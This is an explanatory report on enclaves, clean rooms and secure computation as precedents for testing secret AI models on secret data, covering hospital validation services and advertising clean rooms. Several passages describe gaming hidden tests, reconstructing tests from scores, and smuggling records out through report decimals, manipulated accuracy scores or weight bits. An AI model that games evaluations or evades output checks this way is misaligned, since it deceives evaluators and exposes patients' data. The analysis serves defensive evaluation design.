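# Data Clean Rooms and Enclave-Based Algorithm Validation as Precedents for AI Evaluation Between States

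## Testing a secret algorithm on secret data

Testing a secret algorithm on secret data means running one party's program on another party's records when neither will show the other what it holds. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays will not reveal the software's inner workings to a hospital, because a copy would work as well as the original, and the hospital will not hand over its X-rays, because it owes its patients confidentiality. Yet both want to know whether the software works on this hospital's patients. Advertisers, statistical offices, merging companies and banks face similar problems, and each field has developed its own workaround. AI developers and the outsiders who test their models now face the same problem, and it would be most severe for two rival governments that wanted to test each other's models.

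*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of a diagnostic model on 1,149 X-ray images from seven sites in the United States and India. One machine held the model, another held the images, and the two exchanged scrambled numbers to produce each diagnosis. The accuracy matched that of an ordinary run, but each image took 15 minutes and 60 gigabytes of traffic, whereas an ordinary run takes 0.3 seconds on a 0.3-megabyte file. Processing the full set one image at a time would take twelve days and move about 69 terabytes. Soin and colleagues considered this acceptable, since many machines can work in parallel and the legal agreements for an ordinary test can take weeks or months. This was a trial run, though, using a model entered in a research competition and images that radiologists had already labelled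 for research.

Hospitals have reason to test a vendor's model themselves rather than rely on the vendor's claims. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such models are usually scored by the chance that they rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In outside tests, Epic's first version scored from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the second version did better, scoring from 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another, and they advise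 every hospital to run its own test. Their own data come from after the hospitals had switched the model on, too late to inform that decision.

### What each side is afraid of

The algorithm owner is the party whose model is secret, and the data steward is the party that holds the protected records and is responsible for them. The algorithm owner's first worry is that someone will copy the model. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it without paying. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) describes a less obvious worry, that a buyer who can study the model can design a test it will fail and then ask for a lower price.

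The data steward fears re-identification, in which someone works out whose record is behind an anonymous entry or a published result. It also risks making the test useless if the algorithm's developer learns enough to game it. Volkswagen knew how regulators measured diesel emissions and built engines that ran cleaner under test than on the road. Buchsbaum and colleagues also mention reports that Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, two minutes longer than the German test.

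They prove that, for any finite test on an unlimited range of inputs, some model gets every test question right and everything else wrong. The proof constructs a model that memorises the test answers and gives a wrong answer to any other input. A good score is therefore informative only if the model was developed independently of the test questions.

Even when the questions stay hidden, a seller can slowly reconstruct the test by submitting many slightly different models and comparing their scores. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose releasing only a pass or a fail, with a little random noise near the pass mark. By their analysis, *n* questions can then test roughly *n*² models before someone has to write new ones. A buyer can still set an unreasonably hard test, because secrecy only prevents the buyer from tailoring it to one seller's model.

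### The same problem in AI evaluation

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the same standoff between AI developers and outside evaluators. They write $P_M$ for what the model's owner wants to hide and $R_M$ for what it needs to learn from the evaluator, and they define $P_E$ and $R_E$ the same way for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide, so that $P_M$ and $R_E$ overlap. The problem is *mutual* if $P_E$ and $R_M$ also overlap.

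In AI testing, what each side hides overlaps with what the other wants to see or verify. Developers hide weights, design details, training data and the workings of their safeguards. Evaluators can test better with access to some of these, and they also want proof that the model under test is the one customers get. Evaluators hide their questions and scoring methods, while developers want assurance that evaluators stay within agreed bounds. The easy way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluators work, but this reveals the questions.

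Current practice mostly favours the developer. Evaluators send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. Some developers offer not to keep the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could check this. Leakage is large even without bad intent. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to closed models simply by using them.

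One objection is that openness makes for better tests. Anthropic remarked after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators deeper access and more information. That is a fair reply, but deeper access is what developers are most reluctant to give, so the original problem remains. A double-blind evaluation would solve it by hiding the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a first such evaluation on a proprietary Google model.

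If the two parties are rival governments, they would use a test to learn something specific about each other's models without taking possession of them, such as whether a model can break into computer networks unaided or whether it stays under a limit that both have accepted. A government that can check this has less reason to assume the worst or to fear that it alone is keeping to the limit. The secrets are also more dangerous. Anyone who stole the weights would gain a strategic asset, and a good set of questions about weapons reveals much of what its writers know about them. Buchsbaum and colleagues point to a precedent in arms control, a 2014 scheme for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

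### Three ways out, and what each asks one to believe

The parties can give both secrets to somebody they trust, put both into a sealed part of a computer, or use cryptography to run the algorithm on the data without bringing the two together in readable form. Rajore and colleagues timed all three methods with Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,153 test items.

| Arrangement | What both sides must believe | Time per item | Data moved in all |
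|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | This body is honest, competent and hard to rob | 0.0530 s | 26 GB |
| Enclave | The chip maker's design and keys are sound, and the chip maker does not conspire with whoever runs the machine | 0.0535 s | 26 GB |
| Cryptographic computation | The mathematics and the software are sound and, in the fastest versions, both sides follow the protocol | 12.3 s | 199,000 GB |

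Using a third party requires no new technology, but two parties that distrust each other must agree on one, which can be harder than developing new technology. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist this arrangement because they would lose some control over the test.

The cryptographic route is called secure multi-party computation. The British data-protection regulator, the ICO (2023), explains it with three organisations that want to know their average spending without revealing their individual figures. The first spends £10,000. It splits that figure at random into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, which do the same with their own figures. Each organisation then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the sum, so no organisation sees another's figure. The sums are £14,000, £13,000 and £18,000, which total £45,000 and give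 an average of £15,000.

Running a model also requires multiplication, and Soin and colleagues give a simple example. The vendor has two weights, the hospital has two values from an image, and the result is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The hospital encrypts its values under a scheme that permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers and sends them to the vendor, which cannot read them. The vendor multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products and returns only the encrypted sum, which only the hospital can decrypt.

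Even that number can reveal too much, because cryptography does not hide what can be worked out from the answer itself. A hospital that sent in 1 and 0 would get back $w_1$ exactly, though real models are much harder to work out this way.

A large model does an enormous number of such sums, and the steps between them are poorly suited to encryption. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) reduced one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 128 word fragments to about 1.1 seconds and 0.8 gigabytes of traffic. They assume two servers that follow the rules and do not collude, and their basic set-up hides only the user's input and treats the model as public. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) rates cryptographic methods as the strongest protection it covers, but finds them orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. Cryptography is not a practical option today for frontier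 models, which Trask and colleagues describe as growing past trillions of parameters. The remaining options are the third party and the enclave.

### How an enclave works

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the machine can read whatever is in its memory. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Attestation lets a hospital on the other side of the world check that the enclave is real without taking the operator's word for it. It is a signed report, rooted in the chip, of which software the enclave is running. Trask and colleagues describe the whole sequence.

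1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key for signing, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything that the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
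3. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. This is measurement.
4. The hospital sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the fingerprints together with the nonce and returns the report. The nonce proves that the report is new and not a recording of an old one.
5. The hospital checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. If all of them match, it encrypts its records with a public key that the enclave created at start-up and included in the report. Only that enclave can open them.

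*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) writes the report as $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{Hash}(Code), nonce)$, where $sk$ is the chip's secret key. The vendor goes through the same check before it sends its weights.

A fingerprint shows that the software is the expected software, but not that it is any good. To check that, someone has to read the source code, rebuild the program from it and get the same fingerprint. The trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the promise to hold, is also large. It runs from the chip's built-in code up through the operating system to the test program. Trask and colleagues describe what remains as a bet that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the provider must also guard the hardware against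 physical attack.

Speed is no longer much of an objection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of about 1 to 3% when running language models with confidential computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, though a careless set-up raised the loss to 30 to 40%. They work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

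### A clean room is a set of rules

A data clean room is a service, quite different from an enclave, in which companies analyse combined data under rules on which queries they may run and which results they may take away. A newspaper and a grocer might use a clean room to see whether subscribers who saw an advertisement went on to buy the product. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, wrote in 2024 that clean rooms "are not rooms, do not clean data". Only the rules protect the data, and someone has to set each one. The services often start out with both companies able to see everything.

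An enclave hides a computation from the machine's operator, while a clean room restricts what users may do. A hospital with a suspicious vendor wants both, because either can exist without the other. A clean room on an ordinary server may leave the data readable to whoever runs the server. An enclave without rules will run a program that copies out every patient record, and its attestation will correctly identify that program.

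### Four questions for every case

In code approval, a party examines a program and accepts it before it runs on that party's asset. Two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer can easily approve a short, public program that compares their bank balances, but approval is harder when the program is a trade secret, as the code that runs a commercial model often is. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the program's owner black out parts of the code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

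The ICO warns that an enclave does not protect results unless the program inside it does. Duddu and He make the same point about language models, which can repeat confidential inputs in their answers. Someone therefore has to examine the results for protected information before they are released, which is called output checking. A single accuracy figure reveals little, while a prediction for every patient is more useful to the vendor but much riskier for the hospital.

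Either party, a cloud company or a neutral body could run the machine. A sound enclave makes this choice less important, but it still matters because, in the design by Trask and colleagues, the party that launches the enclave keeps the power to switch it off.

A vendor can submit a better model than the one it sells, and a hospital can feed in false records. Both would pass every check above, because attestation covers the software and doesn't verify that the inputs are honest. The remaining protection is a legal backstop, meaning a contract, penalty or liability that applies where the technical protection fails or does not reach. A hospital can take a vendor to court, but rival governments may have no court that both would obey.

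## Hospital validation of proprietary medical algorithms

EscrowAI is a commercial service that lets a company test its medical algorithm on a hospital's patient records while hiding the algorithm from the hospital and the records from the company. It combines an enclave with clean-room rules on what may leave it. Its maker, BeeKeeperAI, grew out of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which develops medical algorithms and holds patient records, so its founders understood the concerns of both parties.

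### How a test runs

BeeKeeperAI's *Leveraging Privacy Enhancing Technology to Accelerate Secure Data Collaborations* (2024) describes the sequence. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which certifies such services in the United States, adds some details on its product page, *BeeKeeperAI*.

1. The algorithm owner writes a specification of the data its model needs and sends it to a hospital. If the hospital wants to take part, both sides approve a document that describes the model, the data, the required output and any conflicts of interest.
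2. The hospital, as data steward, selects and cleans records to fit the specification. It encrypts them and puts them in its own cloud storage.
3. The algorithm owner encrypts its model and uploads it to EscrowAI, which packages it and sends it to the hospital's cloud account.
4. EscrowAI starts an enclave in that account. The model and the records go in encrypted, and the enclave decrypts both and runs the model.
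5. A report of the kind that both sides approved comes out, and EscrowAI shuts the enclave down.

The hospital approves the project and the form of the report, but nobody there reads the program, even though it runs in the hospital's own cloud account.

### Who holds the keys

*Systems and Methods for Zero-Trust Algorithm Deployment and Operation* (Chalk and Rogers, 2023), a BeeKeeperAI patent application, compares the enclave to a vault. The developer encrypts the algorithm with the enclave's public key and sends it through BeeKeeperAI's central system to the hospital, which never gets a decryption key.

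BeeKeeperAI's role varies between passages of the application. One passage has the central system pass along the encrypted algorithm without a key to it, while another has the enclave contact the central system to get the keys. Chalk and Rogers also describe a "semi-trust" version in which the central system manages the keys and could, in theory, decrypt the algorithm. They suggest that a developer who dislikes this could run the central system itself. In the product, according to BeeKeeperAI's *EscrowAI v1.5.1 System Capabilities* (2024), a third party manages the hardware that stores the keys. Both sides must therefore trust that third party as well as Microsoft, whose cloud runs the enclave.

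A developer need not encrypt the whole package. Chalk and Rogers describe one version that encrypts only the most sensitive layer, usually the weights, and another that splits the algorithm into two files and encrypts one of them. They explain that software written for an ordinary operating system may need changes before it will run in an enclave, and someone has to be able to open the file to make them. Partial encryption could also reassure a hospital, because its engineers could read the code around the weights and check that it only feeds in records and collects predictions.

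### Who gets the report

By default, a hospital deciding whether to buy a model doesn't see how the model performed. According to BeeKeeperAI's 2024 product sheet, only the algorithm owner receives the report unless the hospital has arranged otherwise in advance. BeeKeeperAI's *Innovate Freely, Protect Relentlessly* (2025) no longer mentions this exception. In the patent application by Chalk and Rogers, the report goes to the developer in one passage and generally to the hospital in another.

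The default suits a developer who is improving a model or gathering evidence for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wants proof that a model works across the whole population. It is a poor fit for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. Unless the hospital asks for a copy of the report, it learns nothing about the product from the use of its records, and the developer can withhold a bad report.

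The record of runs offers some protection here. According to Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023), EscrowAI logs which version of the algorithm ran on which version of the dataset, in a ledger designed so that nobody can alter it afterwards. A regulator with access to the ledger could match a reported score to the exact model and data that produced it, and see how many earlier attempts the developer had made.

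### From simulated patients to real ones

The project began in 2020 as a collaboration between UCSF, Intel, Microsoft and the security company Fortanix. *UCSF, Fortanix, Intel, and Microsoft Azure Utilize Privacy-Preserving Analytics to Accelerate AI* (Kurtzman, 2020) announced a first trial on simulated data. The partners chose a working algorithm that identifies which injured emergency department patients need a blood transfusion, so they could compare its results in the enclave with known ones. They also planned to test whether an intruder could access the model or the data. UCSF later spun the work out as a company.

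The algorithms were next run on real records, though BeeKeeperAI and its partner Microsoft give different dates for this. Microsoft describes a demonstration in June 2021 in which an algorithm ran on protected health information at two data stewards. BeeKeeperAI called its 2022 project with the drug company Novartis the first use of confidential computing to run an algorithm on such information without anyone seeing it.

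The Novartis project is the better documented of the two. Novartis had an algorithm for spotting a rare childhood disease, which it did not name. UCSF supplied the records of 28 children with the disease and 2,000 similar patients without it. Several times, Novartis scientists received a performance report, adjusted the algorithm and ran it again on the same records. BeeKeeperAI reported that the algorithm improved significantly, but published no figures.

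Some of that improvement may not carry over to other patients. With 28 cases, catching one more child raises the detection rate by 3.6 percentage points, and a team that keeps adjusting its algorithm to the same children will partly fit it to their quirks. Buchsbaum and colleagues warned of the same problem when they showed how a seller can reconstruct a hidden test from its scores. BeeKeeperAI described the next step as validation at other medical centres, which is the right remedy.

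The episode also weakens a claim that Alan Czeszynski, the company's vice president of product, made to Microsoft. He said the company could prove "with absolute certainty" that a developer had not seen the test data before the final run. The enclave can stop a developer from reading the records through EscrowAI, but it can't show that the developer never got them some other way. A developer who has received several reports on the same records has also learned a good deal about them. A strict test would need records from new patients for the final run, and the ledger could show whether the hospital had supplied them.

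In May 2025 the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and Morehouse School of Medicine began using EscrowAI for models of chronic heart failure. Healthcare Innovation's *Morehouse, Mount Sinai Turn to Collaboration Platform for Rapid AI Development* (2025) reports that both schools are preparing data to a shared specification that includes patients' social circumstances. Developers can then check whether a model works as well in institutions that mainly serve poorer patients. The announcement contained no test results, but it disclosed that Mount Sinai's medical school is an investor in BeeKeeperAI.

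### How much time it saves

Every figure for the time saved comes from BeeKeeperAI or its partners. The UCSF centre behind the project predicted in 2020 that development time would shrink "from 30 months to one day", according to Healthcare IT News' *UCSF, Fortanix, Intel, Microsoft team up to accelerate clinical AI development*. The BeeKeeperAI team later told Microsoft that a typical project might reach the market up to 12 months sooner and save $1 million to $3 million. In its 2024 product sheet, the company promised developers a 60 to 70% shorter time to market. In its 2025 sheet, it promised a saving of 9 to 12 months and 40 to 60% less work to get approvals. The company does not explain in either sheet how it arrived at these figures.

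There seems to be no independent evidence of how much time the platform saves. Microsoft reports that it passed a third-party audit under the US health-privacy law, and CHAI certifies it under rules about conflicts of interest, but neither check measured speed. The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. BeeKeeperAI puts the ordinary approvals process at 9 to 18 months, while Soin and colleagues wrote that the legal agreements take weeks or months.

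Hospitals may agree faster when no records leave their control, but an enclave does not shorten data preparation. Someone still has to clean and label the records before they go into the enclave. Michael Blum, who led the UCSF centre and now runs BeeKeeperAI, told Kurtzman that acquiring, preparing and labelling data accounted for much of the cost of UCSF's earlier algorithms. The process that Chalk and Rogers describe also still includes clearance by an ethics board.

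### MedPerf and the model that scored 95% and 63%

Results from testing at a single hospital may not hold at other hospitals, which have different patients and scanners. Competitions between medical-imaging algorithms have the same problem. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) explains that they usually rely on small, carefully chosen datasets from a few hospitals.

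*MedPerf* (2021) introduced an open-source platform of the same name for testing medical models at many hospitals. The platform belongs to MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities. It sends each model to the hospitals, which run it on their own premises, according to Dana-Farber's *Bridging the Gap Between Medical AI Research and Real-World Clinical Impact*. Dana-Farber also reports that researchers used MedPerf to compare 41 models at 32 sites on six continents in a brain tumour competition. By August 2024, 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study, according to MLCommons.

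This arrangement protects the records but leaves the model exposed, because the hospital controls the machine that runs the model. Academic teams may not mind, but a company that sells its model would. MLCommons first tried enclaves in a proof of concept that protected mainly the data owner. The owner put its dataset in an enclave. A smart contract, a program that automatically enforces agreed terms, limited what anyone could do with the data. According to MLCommons, the contract and the enclave checked each other's integrity before each test.

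In August 2026 MLCommons and Google launched a version of MedPerf that hides both the patient data and the model. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that it runs in Google's Confidential Space, on machines that extend the enclave to Nvidia's H100 graphics chips. Imaging models often need graphics chips to run at a reasonable speed. The patient data becomes available only after attestation, and neither the participants nor Google can see the data or the model's code.

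Researchers are already using it to test brain-tumour models on private MRI scans from several countries. One model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another, so a hospital that relied on the first result might get far more errors than it expected. Mitchell does not name the model or the institutions, or give the number of scans, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap is chance or what caused it. Still, the gap fits with Wong and colleagues' finding that the right alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model at one health system was far off at another.

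### Doing the same test with cryptography

The encrypted X-ray study by Soin and colleagues used CrypTFlow2, a Microsoft Research tool, instead of an enclave. CrypTFlow2 takes a copy of a model's structure with the weights removed and produces two programs, one for the vendor and one for the hospital. The vendor's program then reads in the weights, and only the hospital's side receives the diagnosis. Soin and colleagues checked that the file the hospital received contained no weights. It did contain the model's structure, so the method suits a vendor that needs to keep its weights secret but not its model's design.

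Earlier versions of the tool required more trust. *Secure Medical Image Analysis with CrypTFlow* (Alvarez-Valle, Bhatu and colleagues, 2020) used three parties and assumed that all would follow the protocol. Soin and colleagues wanted to remove the third party, partly because each additional organisation brings more legal work.

A model with 7 million parameters was tested on two sets of chest X-rays, one with 668 images from 500 patients and the other with 481 images from three hospitals and three outpatient centres. It averaged 0.89 on the first set and 0.90 on the second, measured on the scale used for Epic's sepsis model.

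The running time of 15 minutes per image may be longer in a real hospital. The two machines had a connection of 3 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.3 milliseconds, roughly as expected within a single data centre. At that speed, sending the 60 gigabytes for one X-ray takes less than three minutes. At 100 megabits per second it would take 80 minutes, and the longer delay on each of the many exchanges would add to that.

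In newer work, cryptography is already practical for a simple set of diagnostic rules but still slow for neural networks that read images. *Clinical research on secure multi-party computation technology for auxiliary respiratory pathogen diagnosis* reports 2.3 seconds per case for the rules, against 0.15 seconds without encryption. For images, *privateST* used homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on data it cannot decrypt. Processing a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a tissue image took about 12 minutes and 432 gigabytes of memory. The X-rays that Soin and colleagues used had 25 times as many pixels.

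### How an algorithm could smuggle records out

A hospital that uses EscrowAI lets a program it cannot read run on its patients' records. The hospital's protection depends on the report being the only thing that can leave the enclave, and on the check of that report before release. The signature validation that the 2020 partners described would confirm who supplied the program, but a dishonest program from the expected supplier would still pass.

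The crudest way for a developer to extract patient records would be to disguise them as results. If the program wrote its own report, with 200 scores to four decimal places, the 800 decimal digits could hold eighty ten-digit patient numbers. A check that every score lies between 0 and 1 would not detect them. BeeKeeperAI's list of EscrowAI features includes standardised reports and "report content checking and enforcement policies", but no details of what the policies check. In the safest design, trusted software would calculate the scores from the model's predictions and round them, so that the developer could not choose the decimals.

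Even then, a developer could use an ordinary-looking accuracy score to extract information about patients. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a certain senator has cancer. The developer could train the model to recognise the senator's record by age, postcode and blood type, and to misdiagnose some of the other patients if that record mentions cancer. The report would then show an accuracy of 80% instead of 90%, and the hospital would see only a mediocre model. Accuracy on 1,000 patients can take 1,001 different values, so in principle a single score could answer nine yes-or-no questions, and each rerun could answer more.

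To use this attack, the developer has to know in advance what to look for and ruin its own test, so an ordinary company would have little reason to try. But neither the enclave nor a check on the report's format would stop it. People who check outputs by hand, as statistical offices do, would also struggle to catch it, because the figure doesn't look suspicious.

In December 2023 BeeKeeperAI announced that it was extending EscrowAI from testing models to training them. Training creates a much greater risk of leaking patient data, because the developer wants to take the new weights out of the enclave, and weights can hide far more data than a report can. Changing the last binary digit of each weight in the 7-million-parameter X-ray model would hardly affect its diagnoses, and those digits could hold 875 kilobytes of text, or several hundred short patient records.

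Weights can also leak patient data by accident. A model may memorise an unusual patient because no one else in the data is similar, which is a particular danger with rare diseases. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, warns that model updates can reveal information about patient records even when the records are not moved. BeeKeeperAI says in a brochure that the parameters competing systems send between sites may contain data from outlying patients.

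In the training design that Chalk and Rogers describe, the enclave encrypts the new weights before releasing them. This protects the developer but prevents the hospital from inspecting what leaves the enclave. Any inspection therefore has to happen inside the enclave, using software that both sides accept.

### The screening that BeeKeeperAI has proposed

BeeKeeperAI applied for a patent on such an inspection in October 2023. Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Data Exfiltration Prevention in a Zero-Trust Environment* reproduces the US patent office's response, which sets out the main claims. In these claims, the enclave trains the algorithm and then determines whether it came from a trusted source, for example by assessing the developer's reputation.

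If the source is trusted, the software checks only for accidental leaks. It profiles the weights and compares them with the patient data to find where the model has stored a record. If the source is not trusted, the software checks for deliberate theft, using at least one method from a longer list. One method is differential privacy, which usually means adding random noise so that no single patient's record can noticeably change the result. Others check for duplicated data or analyse the model afterwards. If the software detects a leak, it blocks the export of the weights.

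In their earlier application, Chalk and Rogers describe one way profiling might work. The software records how the model's inner layers respond to data from patients in its training set and from patients outside it. The software then trains a second model to tell the two groups apart from those responses. If the second model succeeds, the first has probably retained information about the patients in its training data.

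Sorting developers by reputation is the weakest part of the scheme. A single dishonest employee at a respected company, or a thief who had broken into its systems, would face only the search for accidental leaks. Treating every developer as untrusted would be safer, but noise strong enough to hide one patient also makes the model less accurate, and with 28 sick children in a dataset the loss could be severe. Profiling reduces accuracy only slightly, but it can miss a hiding place that its designers did not think of.

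The patent office issued a non-final rejection of the claims in January 2026. The examiner considered the screening an abstract idea, something a person could in principle do with pen and paper, and therefore not patentable. Neither this legal judgement nor the application itself is evidence of whether the screening works, and the application does not show that EscrowAI uses it.

The cryptographic design of Soin and colleagues avoids most of this trouble. The vendor receives only scrambled numbers and the hospital receives the predictions, so a malicious model has no way to leak the hospital's data. The hospital calculates the score and decides whom to tell, so the vendor has to trust the hospital to report it accurately.

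### Who vouches for the data

A developer that uses EscrowAI cannot see the records, so it must trust that the hospital followed the specification. CHAI makes the data steward alone responsible for confirming this. EscrowAI provides a place to record the confirmation, and BeeKeeperAI never takes possession of the records.

The developer receives a summary of the data along with the model's score. This would reveal a gross mistake, such as using adult patients to test a model meant for children, but not wrong diagnoses. If a hospital has recorded sick patients as healthy, a good model will score badly, and the developer will not be able to tell whether the model or the records are at fault. Careless record-keeping is a more likely cause than fraud, but the effect on the score is the same. The ledger doesn't help, because it shows only which dataset the hospital used.

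Testing at several hospitals helps a little, since one bad dataset will produce an odd result. But in the MedPerf example, results from two sites were far apart, and nobody has suggested that either site supplied bad data. A low score from one hospital is a reason to ask questions, which the hospital's own staff would have to answer.

CHAI tries to address motive instead. Its rules forbid hospitals and developers from withholding unfavourable data or tying payments to a good result, and require both to disclose their financial links. Mount Sinai's publicly disclosed stake in BeeKeeperAI gives the medical school an interest in the platform's success, though not obviously in any one model's score. If EscrowAI fails to enforce the rules, CHAI can warn BeeKeeperAI, then suspend EscrowAI's certification for three months, then remove it for at least a year, but none of these penalties applies to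 a hospital that supplied bad data.

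## Advertising data clean rooms

A data clean room typically helps companies such as a newspaper and a grocer find out whether an advertisement sold anything. The newspaper knows which subscribers saw the advertisement, and the grocer knows who bought what. The computation is much simpler than testing a diagnostic model, and is often just a count. But advertisers ask about the same people week after week, and comparing results that are harmless individually can expose a person. Clean rooms therefore need rules that cover a series of results. A hospital that runs a single test has little need for such rules.

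The New York Times disclosed its first clean-room collaboration in June 2026, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. It reported an international click-through rate 61% above a cookie-based benchmark, though click-through rates do not measure sales.

### One query from start to finish

AWS Clean Rooms, from Amazon's cloud division, is a good example. AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* gives example settings for a manufacturer and a retailer, and the same settings would suit a newspaper and a grocer just as well.

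The two companies must first recognise the same person in both sets of records. Each replaces its customers' email addresses with hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that attestation uses for software. Jane Smith's address gives the same hash at both companies, so the service can match her records without seeing the address. This protection is weak because, although nobody can run the calculation backwards, anyone who has a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. In July 2024 the FTC warned that hashed identifiers are still identifiers, as PPC Land notes. Matching also misses some people. In Google's clean room, for example, an advertiser can match its customers only to ad views by signed-in users, according to Google's *User-provided data matching*.

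The grocer then writes a rule for its table. It can reserve the hashed addresses for matching, so they never appear in results, and release purchases only as counts, sums or averages. It can let the newspaper break results down by region and date. It can also require every query to match the grocer's table with the newspaper's, which stops the newspaper from studying shoppers who don't subscribe.

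Finally, the grocer sets a minimum group size. In AWS's example, the retailer requires each line of results to cover at least 100 different people. The manufacturer, whose own analyst runs the query, chooses 2, the lowest value AWS allows. If two companies set different minimums for the same query, AWS applies the higher one.

The newspaper now asks how many matched subscribers bought the product after the campaign began, with separate figures for those who saw the advertisement and those who did not. The service matches the tables and removes any line based on too few people, without telling the newspaper. It sends the rest to the company the two chose at the start. Nobody reviews the query in advance under this kind of rule. Both companies read the log afterwards, and the grocer checks that the query was one they had agreed on.

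Suppose 1,200 of the 20,000 subscribers who saw the advertisement bought the product, compared with 1,000 of the 20,000 who did not see it. The advertisement may have produced 200 extra buyers, or the people who saw it may have been more likely to buy anyway. The clean room cannot show which is true, but the newspaper could find out by choosing at random who sees the advertisement. One public commenter quoted by PPC Land argued that linking views to purchases often credits advertisements with sales they did not cause, because a brand's strength, price and promotions determine most sales.

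A clean room can also release information about individuals. Under AWS's "list" rule, a query returns rows about people who appear in both companies' data, and advertisers use these lists to choose an audience. AWS can also build a "lookalike" audience, in which one company supplies a sample of its customers and the service finds similar people in the other company's larger table. AWS sends the resulting list only to the owner of the larger table, so the newspaper would learn which of its subscribers resemble the grocer's best customers, but the grocer would not learn those subscribers' names.

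### Who sets the limits

Google's clean room, Ads Data Hub, lets advertisers study who saw their advertisements on YouTube and other Google services. Google owns the advertising data, runs the machines and sets the limits on queries and their results. In Ads Data Hub's standard mode, Google releases most figures only if they cover at least 50 users, or 10 if the query concerns only clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). Software also scans the text of each query for attempts to export user identifiers.

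AWS leaves most of these choices to the data's owner. To allow more complicated queries, an owner can use a "custom" rule and approve them one by one. The analyst saves each query as a template, which the owner reads and adds to a list of permitted queries. If a query uses tables from two owners, both must approve it. To save time, an owner can instead approve a partner's account, but AWS's *Allowed analyses* warns that this permits every query the partner writes, now or later.

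| Type of access | What can leave | Smallest group | Who accepts the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ads Data Hub, standard mode | Totals and audience lists | For totals, 50 people, or 10 for clicks and conversions | Google's software |
| AWS aggregation rule | Counts, sums and averages | The owner's choice, at least 2 | AWS's software, using the owner's settings |
| AWS list rule | Rows about people in both tables | Not applicable | AWS's software, using the owner's settings |
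| AWS custom rule | Whatever the accepted query produces | Optional | The owner, by query or by account |

Other services also give customers these choices. LiveRamp customers set a minimum "crowd size" when they create a clean room. Snowflake (2026) is previewing a design that lets any number of companies take flexible roles, instead of the usual arrangement where one company provides data and another queries it. This design would suit two parties that each want to query the other's data.

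### How two safe results expose one person

Suppose the newspaper submits a list of 1,000 subscribers and learns that 120 of them bought the product. It then removes Jane Smith from the list, runs the query again and gets 119, so it knows that she bought the product. Both results pass a threshold of 50, and neither reveals on its own whether she did. Learning about one person by comparing permitted results for two lists that differ only in that person is called differencing. With 1,001 queries, the newspaper could do the same for everyone on the list.

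The newspaper runs the same query both times and changes only its own table, which it is free to edit, so reading the query beforehand would not help the grocer. AWS describes this attack in its documentation and offers added noise as the defence.

The newspaper might not need a second query. It could have 99 of its staff join the grocer's loyalty scheme and keep their receipts, then ask for the total spending of those 99 people and Jane Smith. This group would meet a minimum size of 100, and subtracting the receipts from the total would leave what she spent. Statistical offices have further rules for small or lopsided groups, but any rule based on group size alone protects poorly against an analyst who already knows about most of the group.

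Differencing also works on test scores. If an AI developer learns its model's score on 1,000 hidden questions and then on 999 of them, the developer can work out whether the model got the omitted question right.

### What the remedies cost

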